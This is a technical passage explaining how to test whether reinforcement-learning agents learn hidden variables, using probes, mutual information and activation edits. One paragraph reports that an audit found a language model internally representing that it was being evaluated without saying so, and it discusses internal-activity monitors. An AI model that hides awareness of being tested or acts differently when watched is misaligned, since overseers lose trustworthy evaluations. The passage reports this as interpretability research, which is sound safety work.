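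The same difficulty arises when demand has several parts. If homes and factories both draw power, the price depends on their total, and a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. Dow and Gorton mention models in which traders have more kinds of information than there are prices, so prices reveal only some of it. *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition* (Goldstein and Yang, 2015) models traders who know about different influences on an asset's value. When those who know about one influence trade aggressively, those who know about the other face less uncertainty and trade more on their own information. More diverse information can therefore make the price more informative.

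*The Informational Role of Spot Prices and Inventories* (Smith, Thompson and Lee, 2014) finds that, for storable goods, the gap between what informed and uninformed traders believe varies with the good's storage costs, the size of shocks, and how strongly supply and demand respond to price. An agent that learned to interpret prices in one market may therefore misinterpret them in another.

### When the full price history is enough

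*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated households that decide how much to save. Prices, such as interest rates and wages, affect the households directly. Like demand for the battery agent, the distribution of wealth across the population matters to them only because it affects future prices. Current prices alone therefore aren't enough for the best forecast of future prices.

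Yang and colleagues point out that a household can forecast without seeing the spread of wealth if it knows the entire history of prices, provided that the price process is stationary and invertible. Stationary means the statistical pattern of prices stays the same over time. Invertible means the household can work out the random shocks driving prices from present and past prices. Suppose each price is 50 plus this hour's shock plus half of last hour's. An agent that starts with a wrong guess about one shock can estimate each later shock by subtracting 50 and half of its previous estimate from the new price, and its error halves every hour. If each price instead included twice last hour's shock, the error would double every hour, so the process would not be invertible.

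A complete history doesn't always replace seeing the hidden variable. In the battery example, demand can change and a brief disturbance can occur in the same hour, but the agent sees only one price, so it can't work out both. A trader who could see that demand was high would expect a price of 58 in the next hour. The agent, having seen prices of 60 and then 50, expects 54.9, which is the best forecast from those prices.

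Storing an endless history is impossible, so Yang and colleagues let their households respond only to current conditions. In the resulting restricted perceptions equilibrium, the households' expectations fit the prices that actually occur, given current conditions, but ignore anything that past prices would add. The researchers tested the effect of this restriction in two economies. In one, where households lend to one another, letting them also remember the previous interest rate hardly changed how much they consumed. In the other, where households own productive capital, total consumption and capital followed nearly the same path as in a solution whose households took the full distribution of wealth into account.

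Forgetting does so little harm there because the current inputs are unusually informative. In the first economy, households directly observe the shock to everyone's income. In the second, the wage is 0.64 times output per worker, and the rental rate on capital is 0.36 times output divided by capital. A household that sees both prices can calculate output from the wage, then capital from the rental rate, and then productivity, without remembering anything. The battery agent sees only one noisy price, so it can't do a similar calculation.

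## How to test whether an agent has learned a hidden variable

A battery agent that trades well may have estimated demand from past prices, or it may follow a simpler rule that usually leads to the same trades. An experimenter can investigate which it does by training the agent in a simulated market, where the simulator records the true level of demand every hour but the agent never sees it. The examples below use the market from the previous section. Its price averages 60 under high demand and 40 under low demand, with a standard deviation of 10, and demand stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.9.

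### Comparing the agent's actions

The weakest test needs no access to the network. The experimenter collects many hours in which the price was 50 and checks whether the agent bought more often when demand was high. The current price is the same throughout, so a consistent difference must come from something else the agent sees or remembers.

An agent may pass the test by responding to something that has little to do with demand. If it sees a clock and demand usually peaks in the evening, it can pass by buying every evening. An agent that sold everything during a run of high prices may also buy simply to refill its empty battery. The experimenter can exclude both explanations by writing the histories by hand, varying only the earlier prices and keeping the hour, the charge and the current price the same.

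An agent that buys at 50 after a price of 60, and sells at 50 after a price of 40, has used the earlier price, but it may only be taking a weighted average of the two prices. The experimenter can check by testing the agent on price histories where a weighted average and the correct belief state lead to different trades. For example, after prices of 60 and then 55, the probability of high demand is 0.92 and the expected next price is 56.7, so an agent with the correct belief state will buy. The best weighted average of the two prices gives a forecast of 53.5, so an agent that relies on it will sell.

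An agent that acts the same way under both levels of demand may still have an accurate estimate of demand. At a price of 20, for example, buying is best under either level. The test is informative only near a point where the best action changes.

### Removing, delaying or scrambling an input

Another behavioural test is to remove evidence and measure how much reward the agent loses. For example, the experimenter can give a trained agent the true current price but replace the earlier prices with those from another day. If the agent earns less, it was relying on the earlier prices. The replacements should be realistic, because an agent that has never seen a row of zeros may trade erratically when it sees one, even if it normally ignores the earlier prices. The experimenter can also delay an input to find out how recent the information has to be.

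The experimenter can also train a new agent without the input. This shows how much the input improves reward when an agent can learn to do without it, but the new agent may find a substitute. If temperature predicts demand, an agent trained without past prices might learn to use temperature and earn as much reward, even though the original agent depended on past prices.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, made a similar comparison. The agent had to steer a simple machine whose state it couldn't see. Adding an input that revealed the state one time in ten and otherwise showed noise raised the agent's success rate from 50% to 90% of the best possible.

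If removing an input lowers an agent's reward, the input matters, but the drop doesn't show what the agent extracts from it. An agent that gets less reward without past prices might have used them to estimate demand, or only to compute their average.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. The experimenter records the network's activity over many simulated hours, labels each hour with the true demand, finds the weights that best fit the labels, and then measures how often the probe is right about new hours. The new hours should come from separate episodes, as they did in Allchin's experiments, because neighbouring hours are so alike that a probe could score well just by matching new hours to similar ones it was fitted to.

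Accuracy alone can be misleading. If demand is high 80% of the time, a probe that always answers "high" is right 80% of the time. Allchin therefore reports

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) ÷ (1 − majority rate)

where the majority rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the majority rate is 0.8 and the probe's accuracy is 0.9, recovery is 0.5, because the probe has closed half the gap between constant guessing and perfection. If high and low demand were equally common, the same accuracy would give a recovery of 0.8.

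Even when a probe recovers the variable well, the result needs several controls. One is to train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs. If it does as well as the probe on the network, the network may just be passing its inputs along. Another is to probe an untrained network of the same design. A recurrent network (one that feeds its memory back into itself at each step) mixes past inputs into its activity even when its weights are random, so a probe may find evidence of demand in the untrained network too. Only the improvement over the untrained network can be due to training.

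A probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's success on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because that probe could learn random labels almost as well.

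*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task only memorises each word's label. The word "love" always has the same label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in part-of-speech tagging, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful.

An experimenter can keep more of the real task in a control by shuffling the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state came. When the labels are shuffled only among states from the same position, a probe can still use position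 to predict them. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better with the real labels.

The agent's own behaviour can also make a probe look more successful than it is. A battery agent that sells at high prices will often have an empty battery when demand is high, so a probe might detect the battery's charge and appear to detect demand. If the experimenter makes the trades at random and feeds the resulting histories to the network, the charge is no longer evidence of demand. But the network may do worse on these histories simply because they are unfamiliar. Lambrechts and colleagues found that their networks' memories contained less information about the belief state as the share of random actions rose, although training increased that information even when every action was random.

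### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can fail even when the network contains the information. Suppose two units in a network are each on or off, and demand is high only when exactly one of them is on. The pair determines demand, but no linear probe can get all four combinations right. A probe can also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer or used too little data.

A more flexible probe could read the two units, but it could also perform computations that the network never did. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to any chosen causal model. The survey recommends using simple probes where possible, and treating a result with caution if only a complex probe succeeds.

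To check whether a network's design could explain a probe's failure to find the hidden state, Allchin trained networks of the same design directly to report that state. If they succeed but the probe fails on the agent trained on reward, the design can't be the reason.

A probe can also become unreliable if developers use its output as a training penalty, because training may change how the network encodes the information without removing it.

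### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a network's memory m and the belief state b, it is

I = sum over m and b of P(m, b) × log₂[P(m, b) ÷ (P(m) × P(b))]

Mutual information measures, in bits, how strongly the agent's memory and the belief state depend on each other. It is zero if they are independent, and unlike a linear probe it captures every kind of dependence. It is hard to calculate for a large network, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to estimate a lower bound. They could check the estimate in one of their mazes, where an optimal agent was equally likely to be in any of 102 states and always had enough information to know which one. The maximum there was therefore log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, and the estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5.

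The measure can mislead when some variables are initially more uncertain than others. Lambrechts and colleagues added four randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the best route through the maze. Even at the end of training, the memory contained more information about these variables than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. It is therefore safer to track each variable during training than to compare variables with each other.

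### Changing the network's activity

An intervention test changes the activity that seems to encode the variable and checks whether the agent's action changes as predicted. Probes and mutual information can't show that the network uses the variable because, as Barez and colleagues point out, activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

In one test, called amnesic probing, the experimenter removes the part of the network's activity that a probe uses to decode the hidden variable, then measures how the agent's behaviour changes. If performance drops, the network probably used that information, though the erasure may have damaged something else. If performance stays the same, the network may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

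A more specific test transplants the information from one run to another. If v is a direction in the network's activity (a particular combination of units, scaled to length 1), the edit is

new activity = old activity + [v · (activity in the other run − old activity)] × v

The experimenter replaces the network's value along the direction v with the value from another run and leaves everything else unchanged. For comparison, the experimenter then makes a change of equal size in a random direction. Almost any large enough change will alter what a network does, so the edit along v counts as evidence only if it produces the predicted action more often than the random change does.

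Allchin applied edits of this kind to seven agents that had received extra training to encode the hidden state. The edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes of equal size. On another task, he trained five agents on reward alone. Probes could also read the state in these agents, but in two of them the edits worked no better than random changes.

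In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that the most accurate probe can find a direction the network hardly uses. They studied a small network trained to predict the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The best linear probe read the belief state almost perfectly, but edits along its directions barely changed the network's predictions. When they fitted a probe with a penalty on large weights, its reading error was about 40 times larger, but edits along its directions left about 100 times less error in the network's predictions.

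The explanation lies in how a probe chooses its weights. For directions that are uncorrelated with one another,

weight = covariance with the variable ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty)

Suppose the network uses a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and ignores another with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe puts most of its weight on the direction the network ignores. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes edits work best, rather than the one that makes the probe most accurate.

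Researchers have also edited the memory of trained policies. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents typically took about 250 steps to settle into a new episode, but about 50 when they started with the memory from an episode in which they had already settled. Randomising a few key dimensions of that memory removed the benefit.

The size of an edit's effect can show which variables matter most. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) tests a network that predicts the next moments of a video game. Edits to the encoded position of the player's paddle changed the network's predictions about 16 times as much as edits of the same nominal size to the ball's encoded position. The network simulates the game for an agent but doesn't choose actions, so this result doesn't show which variables affect the agent's play.

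An edit can also work for the wrong reason, by disturbing several variables at once or by changing the immediate output without changing what the network does afterwards. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires that an edit produce the intended sequence of later states. It also compares the result with those of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

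### A test for the battery agent

A network that copies the current price and has no memory will pass a naive demand probe. A probe that predicts "high" whenever the price is above 50 will be right 84% of the time, a recovery of 0.68. Even an observer who updated the belief state exactly after every price would be right only about 90% of the time, so the highest possible recovery is about 0.8. The network therefore allows most of the possible recovery without inferring anything from past prices. Mutual information has the same problem, because the current price alone provides about 0.49 of the 1 bit needed to determine demand.

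The experimenter should therefore test the probe only on hours when the price is very close to 50. In those hours the current price gives almost no evidence about demand, so a probe on the copying network would be right only slightly more than half the time. The exact belief state would still be right about 82% of the time, because earlier prices identify the previous hour's demand with 90% accuracy and demand has a 90% chance of staying the same from one hour to the next (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). As a control, the experimenter can shuffle the demand labels among these hours and train the probe again.

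A network could still pass by storing the previous price, which alone would identify current demand 77% of the time, close to the 82% figure. A better target for the probe is the probability of high demand, which the experimenter can calculate exactly. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and the second price is 50. The probability is then 0.805 if the first price was 60, 0.898 if it was 80, and 0.900 if it was 100. A linear probe on the raw prices can't reproduce this levelling off, because its output increases at a constant rate as the price rises. If a linear probe on the network reproduces it, the network has done some of the calculation. An untrained network may also level off, because its units have a maximum output, so the experimenter should probe one for comparison. The probe must also work when the experimenter makes the trades at random, so that the battery's charge can't reveal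 demand.

To find out whether the agent uses its estimate, the experimenter can run it once with a first price of 60 and once with a first price of 40. Before the second price arrives in the 40 run, the experimenter replaces the demand component of the agent's memory with the one from the 60 run. If the second price is 50, the agent should buy instead of selling. If the second price is 70, it should sell with or without the edit, because it expects the next price to be below 70 either way (57.9 with the edit and 56.9 without). If the agent buys at 70 as well, the edit has probably changed a plan to buy rather than an estimate of demand. Random changes of equal size should rarely make the agent buy at 50 and still sell at 70.

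An agent that passes may still be tracking whatever keeps prices high rather than demand itself, since in this market only demand keeps them high. To tell which it tracks, the experimenter could train it in a market where power stations sometimes fail and the agent is told when one does. During an announced failure, an agent that tracks demand should not treat the high price as a sign of high demand.

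These tests cover what the agent represents and uses. To find out whether it influences demand, the experimenter would have to run the same simulated days with and without the agent and compare demand.

### Interpretability tools in late 2026

In a simulated market, the experimenter knows which variable to look for and its true value. Researchers who study large language models often know neither, and have recently turned to tools that describe a network's activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe the activity in text and another to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. During an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that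 it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

Such descriptions can fail in much the same way as the naive demand probe. Barez and colleagues warn that the model writing the description may reconstruct the original input and draw its own conclusions from it. For example, it might recover a series of prices from the network's activity and infer high demand, even though the network had not. They report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common in existing tools.

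In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

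## How reward alone puts a hidden variable into a network's memory

Suppose an operator trains the battery agent on cash alone. Training makes some trades more likely and others less likely, and it changes the agent's memory because the trades depend on that memory. No step of this training compares the memory with the true level of demand.

A policy-gradient method makes these changes directly. After the agent takes action a following history h, the method updates the network's weights by

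change in weights = α × A(h, a) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α scales the step. The advantage, A(h, a), is how much more reward follows the action than the agent gets on average after the same history. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

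### Buying at 50

Two price histories from the simulated market both end at 50, but the first starts at 60 and the second at 40. If the agent always reverses a trade an hour later, buying a unit at 50 earns 4.9 on average after the first history and loses 4.9 after the second, and selling does the opposite. For an untrained agent that buys, sells and waits equally often, the average profit is zero after either history, so the advantage of buying is +4.9 after the first and −4.9 after the second.

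A network without memory receives the same input after either history, so both histories change the same weights. They are equally common, and their effects cancel out on average. However long training lasts, the network gets no consistent push towards buying or selling at 50.

Now give the network one memory unit, which stores u × x, where x is +1 if the first price was 60 and −1 if it was 40. A second weight, w, controls how the stored value affects the trade. Buying gets a score of w × u × x, waiting gets 0, selling gets −w × u × x, and each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. While the trades are still almost random, the average push on each weight is

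push on w = 3.3 × u

push on u = 3.3 × w

The 3.3 is two thirds of 4.9, because buying and selling each make up a third of the actions and each contributes 4.9. The two histories no longer cancel, because x and the advantage change sign together.

If both weights start at 0.1, both grow, slowly at first and then faster. If one starts positive and the other negative, the one closer to zero changes sign to match the other. In both cases w × u becomes positive, so the agent learns to buy after 60 and sell after 40. Neither weight would move if both started at exactly zero, which is one reason developers start networks with random weights. The weight u acts an hour before the trade, and training adjusts it using backpropagation through time, which calculates how each weight affected later outputs through the memory.

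This calculation does not include demand. The memory comes to represent the two histories differently because different trades are profitable after each, and the profitable trades differ only because demand tends to last.

In real training, the agent learns from individual trades, whose profits are much noisier than these averages. The profit on a purchase after prices of 60 and 50 has a standard deviation of about 13, and a third of such purchases lose money. The agent would need about 176 such purchases to bring the standard error of its average profit down to 1. Reward gives it even less incentive to turn a remembered price into a proper probability. The belief state and the best weighted average favour different trades after prices of 60 and 55, but buying then earns only 1.7 on average.

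A very simple memory can come close to a belief state. If demand never changed, each price P would add (P − 50) ÷ 5 to the logarithm of the odds of high demand, so the agent would only need to keep a running total. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, construct a linear memory that reproduces the belief state exactly, in logarithmic form, when the hidden state changes in a fully predictable way. They construct another that identifies the state with almost no error when changes are nearly predictable. In the battery market, demand changes one hour in ten, so a running total would make the agent overconfident. After prices of 60 and 55, it would put the probability of high demand at 0.95 instead of 0.92. These constructions show that a suitable memory exists, but not whether training will produce it.

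### Learning to predict the return

Other methods train a network to predict the return from each action, and the agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. In Q-learning, the agent takes action a after history h, receives reward r and arrives at a longer history h′. The update is

change in weights = α × [r + γ × (max over a′ of Q(h′, a′)) − Q(h, a)] × ∇Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the predicted return. The bracket compares the old prediction with a newer one, made up of the reward that has just arrived and the discounted best prediction from the next step.

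If a network is given only the current price of 50, its best prediction is that buying and reselling will break even. That prediction is off by 4.9 after either history, and the network can correct it by remembering the first price.

Predicting returns can require more memory than choosing actions. If the price falls to 35, buying and reselling earns 9.7 on average when the previous price was 60 and 7.2 when it was 40. Buying is best in both cases, so an agent can choose well without telling the two histories apart, but it must tell them apart to predict both returns accurately. Many policy-gradient systems also train a value prediction from the same memory, so training shapes that memory both for choosing actions and for predicting returns.

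Yamin and colleagues prove that if a memory can predict values for a rich enough set of goals, someone could also recover the environment's local transition probabilities from it. The battery agent only earns cash, so it has one goal and this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Beliefs in the memory of Q-learning agents

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning, four times each. At intervals they estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief state, which they calculated separately and never showed to the network.

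In the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the junction at the far end. The rest of the corridor looks the same throughout. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall or taking the wrong turn. To make exploration easier, the researchers directed half of the agent's exploratory moves towards the junction.

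In Mountain Hike, the agent walks across a landscape and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, which is also its reward, so it has to work out its position. In a harder version, the agent starts out facing one of four directions at random and can't observe which. The reward formula leaves out this hidden variable, but the agent needs it to predict where a step forward will lead.

Both the return and the information about the belief state rose during training, and the two were correlated in every environment:

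| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 50, with random slips | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the T-Maze with a corridor length of 50, the kinds of network that earned more at a given point in training also had more information about the belief state. Earnings and information would be correlated over time simply because both rise during training, but that can't explain a difference between networks at the same point. The researchers did not edit the memories, so the experiment is direct evidence of what the networks represented but only indirect evidence of what they used.

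In that T-Maze, no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum return, although the best policy needs only one bit, the direction of the treasure. The agent should always walk right in the corridor, and it can see when it reaches the junction. Most of the remaining information must be about how far along the corridor it is. Q-learning trains the network to predict returns, which depend on this position. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 1.46 from the start of the corridor and 4 from the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that predicting returns usually requires remembering more than acting optimally does.

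Some versions of both tasks included one or four irrelevant variables that drifted at random. During training, the information in the network's memory about these variables generally fell, while information about the useful ones rose. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible return. One kind of network, the bistable recurrent cell, was an exception in the T-Maze. It didn't lose the irrelevant information even with only one such variable, and with four it failed both to gain useful information and to earn a high return.

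### Agents that behave as if they had counted

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different unknown rates. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on four bandit tasks by policy gradient. They drew new payout rates for every episode of 20 pulls, so the network couldn't learn the rates once and for all and had to infer them each time from its own pulls and rewards. (Their ten other tasks trained networks to make predictions directly, so they don't show what reward can teach.)

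The researchers chose tasks with a known optimal solution. When each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, an optimal agent can calculate which lever to pull next from just the number of successes and failures on each lever. After 100 million training steps, the networks earned almost the same reward as the optimal agent. Ten separate training runs for each task converged on this behaviour. Networks given only the last few steps did much worse, so earlier results mattered.

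To compare the memories themselves, Mikulik and colleagues trained models to translate the network's memory into the optimal agent's counts, and the counts into the network's memory. They then checked whether each agent still acted well from its translated state. The optimal agent did, but the network sometimes did not.

The researchers suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so an optimal predictor treats them alike, but a network may store them differently. Training gives it no explicit incentive to merge them.

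In the bandit tasks, an untrained network's memory often matched the optimal agent's counts about as closely as a trained network's did, so the translation alone is weak evidence that reward taught the network something. The match probably arises because even random weights tend to give each history a distinct trace. The trained network's behaviour is better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't turn those traces into good choices.

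Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, extended the comparison to tasks in which the hidden state changes, including a version of the tiger puzzle. They compared networks trained on reward alone with networks whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. In the second kind, the policy gradient trained only the part that chose actions. Even when both kinds acted optimally, the memory of the networks trained on reward alone matched the belief state less closely.

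### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or collision sensor. They received the goal's location and their own position and heading relative to the start, so they could discover walls only by bumping into them. Training by policy gradient took about 2 billion steps.

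In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency, which compares the path taken with the shortest possible one and counts a failure as zero, was 62.9%. A hand-written wall-following rule had a path efficiency of only 46%, even though the researchers told it the better direction to turn at each wall.

Agents without memory almost never succeeded. When the researchers limited a trained agent's memory to its most recent steps, performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking. They also trained agents with the limit in place, since a trained agent might do badly with a shortened memory only because it had not trained with one. Those agents did better, but even with 256 steps of memory they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

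A linear probe could detect from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. Just ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96%. The researchers also trained a larger network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each plan by the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped, divided by the area covered by either. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks moved along the same routes. Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. But the decoder could learn about houses equally well in both conditions, so the difference in scores comes from the agents' memories.

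In another test, a second blind agent received the first agent's final memory and made the same journey. It took shortcuts and reached an efficiency of 85.0%, 22 points above the first agent, but it attempted only journeys that the first had completed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The agent with the trained memory scored 13 points higher than both. The trained memory helped just as much on the return journey, so it contained more than a list of moves to repeat. Because the researchers trained the second agent to use these memories, the test shows that the first agent's memory contained useful information, but the first agent may not have used all of it.

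The agent's inputs didn't show the walls, and it was never given a map to copy, but its reward carried some information about the layout. During training, the reward measured progress by the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal, which depends on where the walls are.

Two variations suggest that agents keep a map in memory when they need one. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths but failed completely in new houses. The layout never changed, so training could build the routes into the network's weights. Among agents with a depth camera, floor plans from trained ones were slightly worse than those from untrained networks on the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents build maps only when the task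 has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the walls with a depth camera has less need to remember them.

### Plans in agents trained without a model

Researchers have recently looked more closely at how such networks compute, using the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These experiments test whether reward can teach a network to represent its own future moves, which, like a hidden fact, aren't in its inputs. They don't test whether an agent infers a hidden fact, because the whole board is visible. The training is model-free, meaning the agent has no separate model of the game for trying out moves.

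Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when they read the network's memory than when they read the raw board. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long route and edited the memory to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when they targeted the agent's path, and 80.6% when they targeted a box's path. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

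The agent's plans became easier to decode over the first 50 million training steps, at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found plans that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and that training rewarded this.

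*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the plans to particular parts of the memory, called path channels. Each path channel covers the whole board, and most represent movement in one particular direction. Learned weights extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along the path and erases it. The weights therefore contain part of a model of how moves change the board, although the network was never explicitly trained to learn one. Preventing the 59 path channels from carrying information between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

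An agent can also respond to something in its reward without representing it in the expected place, as the same network does with path length. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions receive more reward, but the strength of a path channel doesn't reflect the length of the path. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives.

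### Why irrelevant variables fade or persist

Training on reward pushes a network to stop using an irrelevant variable, but pushes it much less to forget that variable. Suppose a network predicts returns and stores u × x, where x is +1 or −1 depending on whether the first price was an odd or even number of cents. A weight w again carries the stored value to the output. If x is unrelated to future prices, using it adds (w × u)² to the average squared error, and training reduces that error by shrinking both weights. But the push on each weight is proportional to the square of the other. If u starts at 1 and w at 0.1, small training steps bring w down to zero while u falls only to 0.995. The network then no longer uses x, but a probe can still read it perfectly.

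So when irrelevant information does fade, as in the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues, something else must remove it. They did not isolate the cause, but competition for space is a likely one. Each memory layer in their networks had only 32 units, and changes that help those units store the treasure's direction can overwrite other information. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues also lost information selectively. When the researchers decoded an agent's earlier positions from its memory, they made larger errors for positions on detours that had looped back on themselves. These detours averaged about 100 steps, and remembering them does little to help the agent reach its goal.

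A network with spare capacity is under less pressure to discard information. The bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues had 512 memory values for a task that needs at most four, so they had ample room to keep the order of results as well as the counts.

An irrelevant variable can also remain readable because it correlates with a useful one. If outdoor temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.8, a linear probe can explain 64% of the variance in temperature from a memory that stores only demand. The experimenter can check for this by testing the probe on hours with the same demand. If the probe can still read the temperature, the network stores information about temperature that can't be inferred from demand.

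Finally, developers often train the memory on more than reward. A network trained to predict its next observation has to encode whatever helps it do so, whether or not that affects the best action. If the battery agent also had to predict tomorrow's temperature, it would need to remember today's even if temperature had no effect on prices. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a trade-off between training signals. Policy gradients alone give sparse and indirect guidance about what to store. Training a memory to reconstruct the whole belief state may preserve irrelevant variation, while training it only on predictions for the task may discard the uncertainty that an agent needs to decide when to look for more information.

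## When training fails to teach the hidden variable

The battery agent can learn about demand gradually, because remembering even one earlier price makes some of its trades more profitable. Other hidden variables bring no extra reward until the agent tracks them almost perfectly. Training can then fail to teach the variable, even though the network is able to represent it and the agent would earn more by knowing it.

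### Steering a state the agent can't see

Allchin built his tasks around finite automata, which are simple machines with a few possible states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. In each episode the machine receives a series of symbols. At each step the agent has a 0.5 probability of getting to choose the symbol, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it gets to choose and how many steps remain, but never the machine's state. Its only reward is 1 if the machine finishes in a winning state and 0 otherwise.

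In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the count so far is even or odd. Unlike with demand, the agent can work out this state with certainty from what it has seen, so it has to keep a running count but doesn't have to weigh probabilities.

Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end. If V(q, r) is the best chance of winning from state q with r steps left, and c is the probability that the agent chooses the symbol, then

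V(q, r) = c × [max over a of V(q′, r − 1)] + (1 − c) × [average over a of V(q′, r − 1)]

where q′ is the state that symbol a leads to. In the parity task, an agent that knows the count is certain to win if it chooses the last symbol, and wins half the time if it doesn't. Its chance is therefore 0.75, whatever happened earlier. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible. All the success rates below are fractions of the best possible in this sense.

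The network's design can't explain the failures below. It was a recurrent network with 128 memory values. When Allchin trained it directly to report the state, it was always right, even on sequences four times as long as those in training.

### Weak and strong training methods

With A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, the parity agent scored 0.66, within noise of random play. A probe identified the state only 1 percentage point more often than always guessing the same state would. Training five times as long made no difference. In another task, the symbols form a binary number and the agent wins if the number is divisible by 3. The same increase in training on this task raised success from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's advantage over guessing from 2 to 34 percentage points.

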